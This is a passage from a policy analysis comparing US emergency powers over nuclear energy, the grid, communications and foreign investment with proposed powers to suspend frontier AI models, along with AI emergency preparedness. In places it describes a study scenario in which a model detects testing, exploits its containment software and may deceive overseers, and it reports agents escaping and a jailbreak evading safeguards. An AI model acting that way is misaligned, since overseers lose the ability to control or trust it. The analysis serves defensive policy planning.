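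Congress could require CAISI to give the secretary a written opinion within 72 hours of any provisional order, stating how confident its testers were and what evidence would change their minds. If the testers disagreed with the secretary, she could keep the order in force but would have to explain why. The opinion would go to Congress with the order, and to any judge who reviewed the order. CAISI could meet the 72-hour deadline only if it had already tested the model or a closely related one, so the speed of an emergency order would depend partly on how much routine testing the government had done.

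## Emergency powers Congress has given over other industries

Emergency orders like those in the FRONTIER Act would be new for AI, but Congress has given officials comparable powers over other industries for more than a century. A 1912 radio law let the president close stations in time of war, public peril or disaster, according to a historical note in the U.S. Code. The later powers that offer the most guidance for AI cover nuclear energy, the electric grid, communications and foreign investment. The grid and communications laws each grant two powers with different triggers.

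| Power | Trigger | Who decides | How long an order lasts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending nuclear licenses (Atomic Energy Act, section 108) | Congress declares war or a national emergency | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No stated limit for a suspension; takeovers only during the war or emergency | Probably a hearing, then a federal appeals court |
| Protecting the grid from attack (Federal Power Act, section 215A) | The president identifies a "grid security emergency" in writing | The secretary of energy | 15 days; each renewal needs a new presidential determination | Probably a request to the department, then a federal appeals court |
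| Relieving power shortages (Federal Power Act, section 202(c)) | War, or an emergency such as a shortage of electricity | The secretary of energy | 90 days, renewable, if the order may conflict with environmental law; otherwise no fixed limit | A request to the department, then a federal appeals court |
| Closing or using radio stations (Communications Act, section 706(c)) | The president proclaims war, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency, or acts to preserve neutrality | The president | As long as he sees fit | None specified, except over compensation |
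| Closing or using wire networks (Communications Act, section 706(d)) | The president proclaims war or a threat of war | The president | Until six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if Congress chooses | None specified, except over compensation |
| Blocking a foreign investment (DPA, section 721) | Credible evidence that a foreign investor might threaten national security, and no other adequate law | The president | Permanently | Constitutional claims, but not the president's findings |
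| Suspending a frontier model (FRONTIER Act, section 8) | An imminent catastrophic risk | The secretary of commerce | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | A hearing before the secretary, then a federal court after a final order |

In every row but the first, the executive branch decides for itself whether the emergency exists.

### Nuclear energy: a monopoly, then licenses

The government built the first atomic bombs, so it already controlled the country's nuclear industry when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act made that control a legal monopoly. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the government ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Private companies could work for the commission as contractors but could not build nuclear power plants of their own.

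Congress ended most of the monopoly in 1954 because it wanted private companies to develop nuclear power. The new statute, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 703* (1954), created separate licenses for commercial plants, for medical and research uses, and for the people who operate the controls. The government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing in 1975.

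The U.S. Code's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to suspend any nuclear license if Congress has declared war or a national emergency and the commission judges the suspension necessary to the common defense and security. Under the same conditions, the commission may take back nuclear material, order a plant to operate, and send people in to run it. The government must pay for damage caused by taking back material or running a plant, but the section doesn't require compensation for a company whose license is suspended.

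The commission has probably never used this power, since Congress last declared war in 1942 and has left declaring national emergencies to presidents. For an ordinary safety problem, it can use its peacetime authority to close a plant immediately. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators were sleeping on the job, and the reactors stayed off for about two years. The commission had already licensed the plant and its operators, and the inspectors it had stationed there could check for themselves that the reactors were off.

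Congress could also use the commission's nuclear rules to help define "adequate evidence", which the FRONTIER Act does not define. Under those rules, a company can challenge an immediate closure by arguing that it rests on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error instead of adequate evidence.

Parts of nuclear licensing would carry over to AI. Congress could require a license to run a very large training cluster because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are expensive, made by few suppliers and possible to count. Counting is much less useful after a model has been trained. Inspectors can notice when plutonium is missing, but someone who steals a model's weights copies a file and leaves the original where it was. An official who seized the developer's copy would not know whether others existed.

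Applying the 1946 approach to AI would be harder. The government had a monopoly on nuclear technology at the start and could keep the underlying science secret, while private companies built today's frontier AI models, partly from published research. To nationalize those models, the government would have to take over working businesses with millions of customers. Supporters could argue that a sufficiently dangerous technology would justify the disruption.

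### The electric grid: attacks

In December 2015 Congress gave the secretary of energy a power to respond to emergencies on the electric grid. Under section 215A of the Federal Power Act, the president must first identify a grid security emergency in writing. The emergency can be a physical attack, a solar storm, an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that can destroy electronics) or a malicious act using electronic communication, such as a cyberattack. It must significantly harm the reliability of important parts of the grid and, unless it is a physical attack, must do so by disrupting essential electronic devices or communications networks. The president can also identify an emergency when there is "imminent danger" of such an event.

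The secretary may then order, without notice or a hearing, any emergency measures needed to protect or restore the grid. The orders can bind owners, operators and users of important parts of the grid. Each order lasts at most 15 days, and the secretary can reissue it only if the president determines in writing that the emergency continues or the measure is still necessary. The president must promptly explain each determination to Congress.

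On that schedule, a president would have to make nine determinations to keep a model offline for 135 days, the combined length of one provisional and one final order under the FRONTIER Act. That would make it hard for a president to extend a suspension out of habit, but one dealing with several crises at once might let a necessary order lapse.

If an AI agent attacked the computers that control the grid, section 215A would probably apply. The secretary could order utilities to disconnect the affected equipment or run it by hand. If the agent was running in a large data center, the secretary could perhaps order the local utility to cut power to the data center. Officials couldn't use the section against a model that was helping someone make a pathogen, because every order has to protect the grid. A company could argue that an agent acting without human instructions had not committed a "malicious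 act". No president appears to have identified a grid security emergency, so these questions remain open.

### The electric grid: shortages and the coal plant orders

The government has used the older grid power, section 202(c), much more often. It dates from 1935 and lets the secretary of energy order a power plant to run, or a utility to share electricity, during a war or an emergency, without any finding by the president. The emergency can result from a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes".

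The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* found that emergency orders have covered periods from a few hours to more than a year. During a Texas heat wave in September 2023, the Department of Energy let one coal-fired unit and 16 gas-fired units exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days. The longest series of orders in the report, for an aging plant in Virginia, ran from June 2017 to March 2019.

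In May 2025 the department began using section 202(c) to stop coal plants from closing. The first was the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, which its majority owner, Consumers Energy, had planned to shut on May 31. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists other plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado. The department kept replacing its 90-day orders for Campbell with new ones. The Michigan Attorney General (2026) asked it to reconsider the fifth order, which ran to August 16, 2026, more than 14 months after the planned closing date.

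Michigan and environmental groups also sued over the first order. At a hearing in the D.C. Circuit on May 15, 2026, the department's lawyer argued that "substantial evidence" showed an emergency on the regional grid, Utility Dive reported. Supporters can add that a utility can't easily reopen a plant it has dismantled, so officials have to act before blackouts happen. Michigan answered that the department had never before delayed a plant's retirement without a request from the utility or a local government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand*. *Niskanen Center files amicus brief in federal suit over DOE's intervention* (Olson, Sercy and Norris, 2026) describes a brief from a think tank and two MIT economists who considered the order unnecessary.

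The judges pressed both sides on what counts as an energy emergency, according to S&P Global, and E&E News' *Judges question coal plant emergency orders* reported that the panel seemed skeptical of the order. The same argument could arise over AI. A secretary who believes a risk will grow for years may be tempted to treat a long-term policy problem as an emergency, because an emergency order is much quicker than a new law.

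Electricity customers are likely to pay for the Campbell orders. Consumers Energy spent about $254 million to keep the plant running through December 2025 and earned $119 million from it. It asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity prices, to let it collect the remaining $135 million from customers in the region, according to Utility Dive. Danis (*The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act*, 2026) put the bill at up to $180 million by March 2026 and wrote that customers would owe it even if a court overturned the orders.

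Courts also have a hard time stopping the practice because each order expires so soon. The Yale Journal on Regulation noted that the case argued in May concerned only the first order, although the department had since issued three more and would presumably follow the court's ruling in later ones. The government had also asked the judges to leave the order in place while the department did more work on it, if they found no emergency in the record.

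The FRONTIER Act's renewable orders could produce the same problem. Although the bill directs courts to act quickly, an appealed case could easily outlast the order it challenged. Congress could fix this by making a challenge to one order automatically cover every renewal of that order.

Congress could also make renewals depend on an outside technical judgment. *Amendment to H.R. 9022* (Castor, 2026) proposed in June to cut off funds for section 202(c) orders in any region that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's reliability standards, had rated "Normal Risk". An AI statute could similarly stop the secretary from renewing a suspension once independent testers had rated the model's risk as ordinary. But a secretary with newer intelligence than the testers would have to wait for them to change the rating before renewing the suspension.

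### Communications: closing a network or taking it over

In July 1918, during the First World War, Congress authorized President Wilson to take over the country's telephone, telegraph, cable and radio systems. Six days later he put every telephone and telegraph system under the postmaster general from the end of the month. The companies' managers kept running the systems day to day, and the government gave them back a year later.

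That authority ended with the war. The Communications Act of 1934 then gave the president emergency power over radio but not over wires. President Roosevelt used the radio power three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Eight days later, *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), a report by the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, recommended a similar power over wires. Several thousand independent companies owned telephone lines, and the committee thought the government couldn't stop to negotiate with each of them in an emergency. The committee added that no agency planned to take over communications in general. Congress passed the measure in January 1942.

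The committee's argument is weaker for frontier AI because a president could call the heads of all the leading American developers in one afternoon. It is stronger for open-weight models, which thousands of businesses may be running on their own computers.

Both powers are still in section 706, which appears in the U.S. Code under the title "War powers of President". The wire power applies in fewer circumstances and has a time limit. Congress can also end the president's use of it early by a concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature. That check probably no longer works, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't overrule the executive branch without giving the president a chance to veto.

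If the government uses a company's network, the president decides how much compensation is due. A company that thinks the amount is too low gets 75% of it and can sue for more. As in the nuclear law, the promise of payment applies when the government uses the property, not when it only orders it closed. The penalties are weak by modern standards. A company that disobeys usually faces a maximum fine of $5,000, though an individual can go to prison for a year.

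The U.S. Department of Justice argued in an opinion that, instead of seizing a radio station, the president could control it just enough to block messages harmful to national security and foreign policy. Such an order would disrupt less of a company's business, but it would involve officials in deciding which messages people could send.

In peacetime, FEMA's *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications* cites section 706 as a basis for the rules on carrying government emergency alerts. Critics worry about its other possible uses. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls some of the powers "perhaps troubling" because a president can invoke them without asking Congress. Gigafact explains that some people have read the section as an internet "kill switch". Sen. Rand Paul and a bipartisan group of senators proposed amending it in September 2020.

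Section 706 would be a poor way to suspend an AI model. The president would have to proclaim at least a threat of war before closing the cables that carried the model's traffic, and closing them would also cut off everyone else who used the same data center. The president could try to close the data center as a "facility" for wire communication, but the developer would argue that a computer running a model does much more than transmit messages. The radio power can be used in more situations, but it doesn't fit a data center either, because it lets the president close only radio stations and devices suitable as long-range navigation aids. The Institute for Law & AI calls the radio power "somewhat less promising" for AI oversight than the Defense Production Act or export controls.

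### Foreign investment: blocking a single deal

Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets the president block a foreign investment in an American business. Congress added it in 1988, after the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. Fujitsu gave up under political pressure, but opponents of the deal complained that the government had no legal power to stop it, as Abdelhady recounts. President George H. W. Bush issued the first order in 1990, making a Chinese state-owned company sell an American maker of aircraft parts.

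The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials chaired by the treasury secretary, investigates each deal. The U.S. Code gives it 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide, so the process can take 120 days after it formally begins. To block a deal, he must find credible evidence of a threat to national security and determine that no other law except IEEPA gives enough protection.

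During the review, the director of national intelligence writes an analysis of the threat. The director is a nonvoting member of the committee and has no role in policy. In June, the Commerce Department both assessed how dangerous a model was and decided what to do about it. An AI statute could separate these jobs, as the committee does, by giving the assessment to CAISI and the decision to another official.

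Presidents have blocked only about a dozen deals, because companies usually accept the committee's conditions or drop the deal first. Even after a president blocks a deal, negotiations may continue. In January 2025 Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, and in June Trump allowed it after the companies gave the government a "golden share" with a veto over some business decisions. Anthropic made a similar bargain in 2026 when it agreed to work with officials on future models as the government lifted its suspension. Such bargains can reduce a danger without a ban, but they also let officials obtain promises that Congress never authorized them to demand.

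In February 2026 the Justice Department sued for the first time to enforce an order under section 721, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). Suirui, a Chinese company, had bought Jupiter Systems in 2020 without telling the committee. Jupiter is an American company whose display equipment the military uses. Trump ordered Suirui in July 2025 to sell Jupiter within 120 days, and the department sued because Suirui hadn't.

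Both sides accepted that the court couldn't review the president's findings. The judge still let Suirui argue that the government had denied it due process, but decided that the company had received enough notice and evidence. On May 26 she put Jupiter under a receiver, an outside manager who answers to the court. Congress could authorize the same remedy for an AI developer that defied a suspension order, since a receiver could disconnect the model while engineers kept the company's other services running.

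The comparison with AI fails mainly because section 721 applies to one transaction at a time. A transaction has a named buyer, a contract and usually a closing date, so officials can examine it before anything changes hands. An AI developer may update its model every week, and someone may discover a new jailbreak the day after testing ends, so a 120-day review would be far too slow to address a broken safeguard.

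The section's safe harbor is more useful. The government can investigate an unreported deal years later, as it did with Jupiter, but usually can't reopen one the committee has cleared. This gives companies a reason to report deals they might otherwise not report. Congress could similarly encourage developers to submit models to CAISI by promising that a model wouldn't be suspended over facts the testers had already considered. This protection would have to end if the model changed or someone found a new way around its safeguards, so it would be weaker than the protection for a cleared merger.

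Section 721 is also directly connected to the June suspension through the export statute that Lutnick cited. The committee can review some small foreign investments in companies that make "critical technologies", which include emerging and foundational technologies controlled under that statute. If the Commerce Department formally put frontier models in that group, the committee could review small foreign investments in a developer that came with a board seat or access to technical secrets.

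### What the grid law settled in advance

Section 215A deals with several practical problems that the FRONTIER Act leaves open, including who pays for obeying an order. If a grid company prudently spends a substantial amount to obey an order and can't recover it through normal prices, FERC must set up a way for the company to recover it. When an order makes a company protect the power supply of a critical defense facility, the facility's owner or operator pays the extra cost.

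Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill has no such provision. Copying the grid rule exactly would be a mistake, because a utility under attack is usually a victim, while an AI developer may have created the danger. Compensating every suspended developer would reward carelessness. A cloud provider that had to shut down a customer's model would have a better claim to compensation, as would a developer whose model turned out to be safe. Paying them would require a fund, since no regulator sets AI subscription prices. The fund should not come out of the Commerce Department's budget, because some officials might hesitate to issue an order if a mistake would cost their department money.

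The grid law also protects companies that obey emergency orders. If an order makes a utility break a reliability standard, the utility isn't treated as having violated it. U.S. Congress' *FAST Act* (2015), which created section 215A, protects a utility that follows a section 202(c) order, even if a court later sets the order aside. Section 215A extends that protection to companies that follow orders issued under it, but does not require courts to dismiss claims of gross negligence.

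An AI developer would have no comparable shield under the FRONTIER Act. A hospital whose scheduling system stopped working during a suspension could sue the developer for breach of contract. Contract law often excuses a company that obeyed a government order, but the developer might still spend years in court. A shield would remove one reason to delay complying. It should cover only what the order required, so people harmed by the model before the suspension could still sue.

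If time allows, the secretary of energy must consult affected companies, an electricity industry council, federal agencies and the governments of Canada and Mexico about how to carry out an order. The under secretary is the only person the FRONTIER Act requires the secretary of commerce to consult. A brief discussion with Anthropic in June might have shown Lutnick that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. An AI statute could require the secretary to consult the developer, its cloud provider and agencies that rely on the model, unless even an hour's delay would be dangerous.

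Under section 215A, officials must also try to give key company staff temporary access to classified information about the emergency, and help them get security clearances in advance. A similar rule would help with the FRONTIER Act's hearings, which have no exception for classified evidence.

Congress gave the Energy Department 180 days to write procedures for these orders. The U.S. Department of Energy (2018) published them in January 2018, about 19 months late. The procedures settle questions that could cause confusion in a crisis, such as when an emergency officially begins. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it begins once the president has given the secretary the written determination. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act doesn't require the Commerce Department to write any procedures.

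Congress could decide so much about emergency powers over the grid partly because utilities were already regulated. They had followed mandatory federal reliability standards since 2007, and FERC and state commissions knew their finances. Utility engineers would have dealt with regulators for years before receiving an order from the secretary of energy, while a small AI developer might have no serious contact with the Commerce Department until it ordered the developer to suspend its model.

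## Preparing the government before an AI emergency

Since 2011, power companies and officials in North America have practiced responding to attacks on the grid every two years in an exercise called GridEx. No regular exercise on that scale appears to exist for an AI emergency. Such practice matters because a suspension can come too late, and other developers usually match a dangerous capability within months or years. Once a capability has begun to spread, the government can still limit the damage, but it will depend on the people, money and plans it already has.

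### What nine months of warning could buy

Suppose testers find in March that an unreleased model can break into the controllers that run water treatment plants. If they expect a model that anyone can download to match it by December, officials have nine months to prepare.

In this case, the testers first have to know whom to tell, including CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which leads federal work on protecting water systems. A written plan should already specify which agency is in charge and who calls the companies that make the controllers. An exercise would have shown whether the plan works and whether anyone at the EPA has the clearance to read the test results. The government would also need engineers who understand industrial equipment, and computers secure enough to keep foreign governments from stealing the model while it is run against copies of that equipment.

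The United States has about 150,000 public water systems, and many are too small to employ a cybersecurity specialist. A reserve fund would let the government pay for repairs from the first week of an emergency. Congress can approve emergency money without such a fund, but that takes time even when the danger is obvious. In 2020, it passed its first pandemic spending law in early March, about five weeks after the health secretary declared a public health emergency.

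The companies that make the controllers could use the model itself to find the flaws. CSET suggested that Congress could require developers to offer a model with sophisticated hacking abilities first to the defenders of critical infrastructure. The June 2026 executive order invites developers to do something similar but doesn't require it. Early access increases the risk of theft, since someone could steal the model from any organization that receives it. Attackers can also study a published fix to work out what the flaw was, so utilities that are slow to install it may be more vulnerable for a while.

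Early access helps less against a biological attack. A software company can send a fix to thousands of plants overnight, but no one can make people immune to a new pathogen that quickly. Preparation would mean spotting outbreaks early, stockpiling masks and drugs, and getting companies that make custom DNA to check what their customers order. Most of this work would be worth doing even if AI never helped anyone make a pathogen.

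### The 2024 study, and what has changed since

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the federal government could detect and respond to three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users get around the safeguards of a public model and use it to develop biological weapons.

The loss-of-control scenario begins at a company that uses AI to do AI research. One generation of models makes the research two or three times faster, and the next makes it about ten times faster. Tests show that the new model can detect when it is being tested and find flaws in the software that contains it, and that it may soon be able to deceive its overseers reliably. The company keeps using it because it fears that a less careful rival will overtake it. A few employees are alarmed but don't know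 whom in the government to contact. National security officials have heard of the danger but consider it less urgent than China or terrorism.

Wasil and colleagues argued that officials should prepare for threats that many experts find plausible, because experts might not agree until an emergency was close. They did not claim that these threats were likely. They found that the government had serious gaps in its ability to detect threats, and that the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of the country's readiness for disasters, did not cover AI. They made ten recommendations, most of which the government has not carried out.

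| What the study recommended | Where things stand in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular government interviews with developers' employees | No public program; CAISI deals with developers under voluntary agreements |
| Auditors or resident inspectors inside companies | No government inspectors; companies have promised to hire outside auditors |
| A hotline staffed by AI security experts | None announced; the FRONTIER Act would create a channel for reporting incidents |
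| An AI emergency preparedness unit | The Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy, but no statute requires it to exist |
| Plans for specific scenarios, and regular drills | No public plan for any of the three scenarios; CISA held two exercises with industry in 2024 |
| Clear responsibilities for each agency | Split mainly among the NSA, CAISI, CISA and the new force |

In June 2024, CISA held its first exercise simulating a cyber incident involving AI. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry worked through the scenario for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. After a second exercise, CISA published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. But the agency lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, including people who would respond to a real incident.

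The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed part of this agenda. It recommended that CAISI work with industry to include AI in standards for incident response, and that CISA revise its response guides to match. It also proposed agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing during a national emergency. These ideas were sensible, but the plan could not appropriate money for them.

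Real events have since resembled two of the scenarios. The Hugging Face attack began when OpenAI's agents escaped, although they did not take control of OpenAI. The Fable jailbreak was a way around a public model's safeguards, but the danger was hacking rather than biology. Officials heard about the jailbreak from Amazon, and a proper warning system would not depend on which companies happen to have contacts in government.

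iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report on a meeting between AI companies and the administration, gives dates for the promises in the September accord. The companies are to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year and, according to the White House, they want the independent board to meet by January 31, 2027. These bodies could warn of a danger earlier, but they would not tell a hospital or water utility how to respond.

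### The 2022 catastrophic risk law: an assessment but no public strategy

Congress has already ordered the government to prepare for disasters this large. Sens. Rob Portman (R-Ohio) and Gary Peters (D-Mich.) sponsored the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill. It covers risks that could set back human civilization worldwide, including nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies such as AI.

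The act gave the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) a year to assess the risks and report to Congress. They also had to update federal emergency plans with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Within a year of adding the strategy, the department had to test it in an exercise and send Congress recommendations.

The department delivered the assessment, which RAND, a research organization, published in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. The assessment found that AI could make other catastrophes worse, including pandemics and nuclear war, and that estimates of the risk from AI itself were especially uncertain. Neither a strategy nor an exercise to test one appears to be public.

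The act's timetable may help explain why. The deadline for the exercise depends on when the strategy is finished, so if a department never finishes the strategy, the exercise is never due. Congress could avoid this by setting a calendar date for each step and requiring an exercise even if the strategy is still a draft, since an exercise that went badly would show what the draft lacked.

The act also requires a new assessment only every ten years, which is reasonable for supervolcanoes but far too slow for AI. Because the act concerns global disasters, it would not prompt anyone to plan for a deadly blackout in a single state.

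In March 2025 Trump signed an order that gave states and localities a larger role in preparing for disasters. Local officials know their own hospitals and water systems, which is a good argument for the change. But states lack the classified knowledge that some AI tests require, so they would still depend on the federal government for warnings.

### BioShield: promising to buy what nobody else would

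After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, the government wanted new vaccines and drugs against biological weapons. Companies had little reason to develop them, because the government was the only likely customer and might never buy. The Project BioShield Act of July 2004 let the health secretary promise to buy a product years before it was ready. Congress provided $5.6 billion for ten years of purchases.

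The first big contract, signed in November 2004, was for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small California company. The government agreed to pay $877.5 million, but most of it only on delivery, so VaxGen had to finance years of difficult development itself. VaxGen ran into technical problems and missed a deadline, and the government canceled the contract in December 2006.

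That month Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which addressed the weakness VaxGen had exposed. The act created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to fund development before a product was ready to buy, and allowed larger payments as companies reached milestones. It authorized $1.07 billion for this through fiscal 2008. It also put an assistant secretary in charge of the health department's emergency work, so Congress could hold one official responsible.

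The two laws have produced results. BioShield has added more than a dozen products to the national stockpile, including treatments for anthrax, botulism and radiation sickness. When the coronavirus arrived, BARDA already had staff who knew how to write vaccine contracts, and in April 2020 it committed up to $483 million to Moderna's vaccine. The 2004 act also expanded the Food and Drug Administration's power to authorize unapproved products in an emergency, which let Americans get Moderna's vaccine in December 2020.

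Stockpiles need continual spending, however. BioShield had paid for millions of doses of a smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox. When mpox spread in 2022, the national stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses because most of the earlier ones had expired. The manufacturer was holding more in Denmark for the US government.

A purchase guarantee would suit only part of AI defense. Banks already pay for security software, so that market needs no guarantee. But few private customers would pay in advance for a tool that finds copies of an escaped model on other people's computers, or for fixes to industrial controllers whose makers have gone out of business. Congress could authorize the government to buy such tools and fixes in advance and to pay suppliers as their products pass tests, as BARDA does.

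### The cyber response fund

The Cyber Response and Recovery Act, part of the November 2021 infrastructure law, gave the secretary of homeland security an emergency declaration power that comes with funding. The secretary may declare a "significant incident" after consulting the national cyber director, but must find that a damaging cyber incident has happened or is likely to happen imminently, and that other available resources probably aren't enough.

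A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it. While it is in effect, CISA coordinates the federal response and can draw on the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help public and private victims, for example by finding intruders or replacing damaged equipment. Congress gave the fund $20 million a year for five years. Because the declaration does not let the secretary command a private company, it is much easier to accept than an emergency order against a developer.

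The secretary can also sign standby contracts with private response firms before an incident. Few agencies could afford to keep hundreds of top specialists waiting for a disaster, but a contract can settle the firms' prices, security clearances and response times.

No secretary appears to have made such a declaration, possibly because the fund is small. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, cost its parent company about $3 billion that year, or 30 times what Congress had set aside for the whole country over five years. Making a declaration also means publicly admitting that the government needs help, which few secretaries would want to do.

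The law would probably apply to an AI agent attacking a power company's computers, but it would not cover a model that gave a terrorist group instructions for making a pathogen, because no computer system would have been affected. The declaration power expires in November 2028 unless Congress renews it.

### What Congress has done for AI

Congress has put much of its AI preparedness work into the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland. The fiscal 2026 version, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must study systems more advanced than any that now exist, including artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most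 intellectual work).

The committee must also consider what adversaries are building and how people could override such systems. It must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and it shuts down at the end of that year. Its work is a useful start on forecasting, but its job is to prepare the military. It has no money for civilian defenders and no power over developers.

The fiscal 2027 defense bill is not yet law. The House passed its version on July 22 by 219 to 206 (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version 18 to 9 in June, but Senate Democrats blocked debate on it in July over the war with Iran and the level of spending. Staff began merging the two versions in September anyway (Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026)). As of December 4, leaders expected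 to release the final text within days. The senior Democrat on the House committee doubted that Trump would sign a compromise.

The House version of the FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) would create a program to find, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. The program would give the government practice in investigating AI failures, and other agencies could copy its methods. The Senate version would order a department-wide system for deploying AI agents and create a new under secretary for cyber, information and networks (MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). These provisions would not help a civilian hospital or utility prepare for an AI emergency.

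The chip measures that leaders have agreed to attach could help officials anticipate an emergency. One would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. If officials know where large numbers of chips are, they have a better chance of guessing who could train a dangerous model.

Sens. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, offered an amendment that deals more directly with an AI emergency. It would give companies an antitrust defense for sharing information or assistance to address an AI security risk (Congressional Record, 2026). The defense would also cover agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI, as long as the companies first notified the attorney general in writing, describing the risk and the restriction.

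The second part would make a joint pause much easier than section 708 of the Defense Production Act does. Companies would not need the government to approve their agreement or to find that national defense is threatened. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce the risk, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement whose real purpose was to suppress competition. The amendment also counts AI that autonomously improves itself as a security risk if the self-improvement creates a reasonable risk of another listed harm, such as loss of control.

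The amendment's ban on fixing prices and dividing up markets applies only to information sharing, not to agreements to delay. A court would probably still reject a delay whose real purpose was to raise prices, but Congress should apply the ban to both. The senators filed the amendment on July 13. Debate on the bill failed to start the next day, so the Senate has never voted on the amendment.

A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members, also intends to respond rapidly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, according to Lau and colleagues. Its members would use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what had happened. That could help Congress react sensibly, but a caucus can't carry out an emergency response, such as sending engineers to a water plant.

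### Assembling a preparedness statute

An AI preparedness law could take most of its parts from these precedents.

| Part | Model | Change for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible official | The assistant secretary created in 2006 | Cover cyber, biological and loss-of-control emergencies |
| Assessment, plans and exercises | The 2022 catastrophic risk law | Assess every year; hold an exercise by a fixed date |
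| Declaration and fund | The 2021 cyber law | Include biological dangers and escaped models; allow a declaration on test results alone |
| Advance purchases | BioShield and BARDA | Buy only defenses that have no private market |
| Early access | The June 2026 executive order | Make it a duty, and pay for small utilities to use it |

Congress would first have to choose where to put the responsible official. CISA knows the companies that run critical infrastructure, CAISI knows the models, and the health department would have to deal with a pathogen. Congress could put the official in the Department of Homeland Security, which already coordinates disaster response. It could also require CAISI to warn the official and the affected agency within 24 hours of finding a serious new danger. The official should also receive incident reports. Because an official who can only coordinate may end up waiting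 for other departments, the law should let the official assign tasks once the secretary has made a declaration.

An emergency declaration should be available before an attack, perhaps when CAISI certifies that a model has a dangerous capability and that others are likely to match it within a year. That test is much looser than the FRONTIER Act's, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. The looser test makes sense because the declaration would release money and specialists without restricting anyone's product, so declaring an emergency too early would waste money but not shut down a business.

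The law could also create a reserve of AI specialists, similar to the National Disaster Medical System, whose doctors and nurses keep their ordinary jobs and become temporary federal employees when the government sends them to a disaster. AI engineers could get clearances and train with the government for a few days a year. Many would work for AI developers, so the law would have to bar them from working on incidents involving their own employers or close competitors. That might exclude the people who know the AI model best, but they could still help as representatives of their company.

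Getting the work done on time may be harder than writing the law. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate's defense bill contains many travel restrictions on officials who have not yet met its objectives. Congress could likewise bar a secretary from flying to conferences until the AI exercise has taken place, which would probably lead the secretary to schedule it.

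### Offices that outlast the threat

The main objection to such a law is that emergency offices and funds rarely go away. Once Congress funds them, their staff have a reason to keep finding threats, and their suppliers have a reason to lobby for more purchases. Nobody can say how large an AI fund should be, because nobody knows how likely the emergency is.

Biodefense provides some evidence for this. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccines from one company had taken up nearly half of the national stockpile's budget for most of the previous decade. The government handed out most of its N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and largely failed to replace them before 2020. It kept paying to prepare for the previous attack while neglecting a cheap item that would have helped in several kinds of emergency.

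An AI fund could go wrong in the same way. If the first emergency were a cyberattack, officials might spend the next ten years buying network security while biological threats became the greater danger. A yearly assessment would help, as would a cap on the share of the money that any single product or supplier could receive.

Bullock makes the opposing case, arguing that the government should start now to build the skill to regulate AI, because an agency can't develop it in days or even months. Bullock thinks AI may have extremely serious effects on national security within ten years, and possibly within two, and that the country may then need serious regulation. The federal government would have to do that work, because states lack the resources and can't run national security projects.

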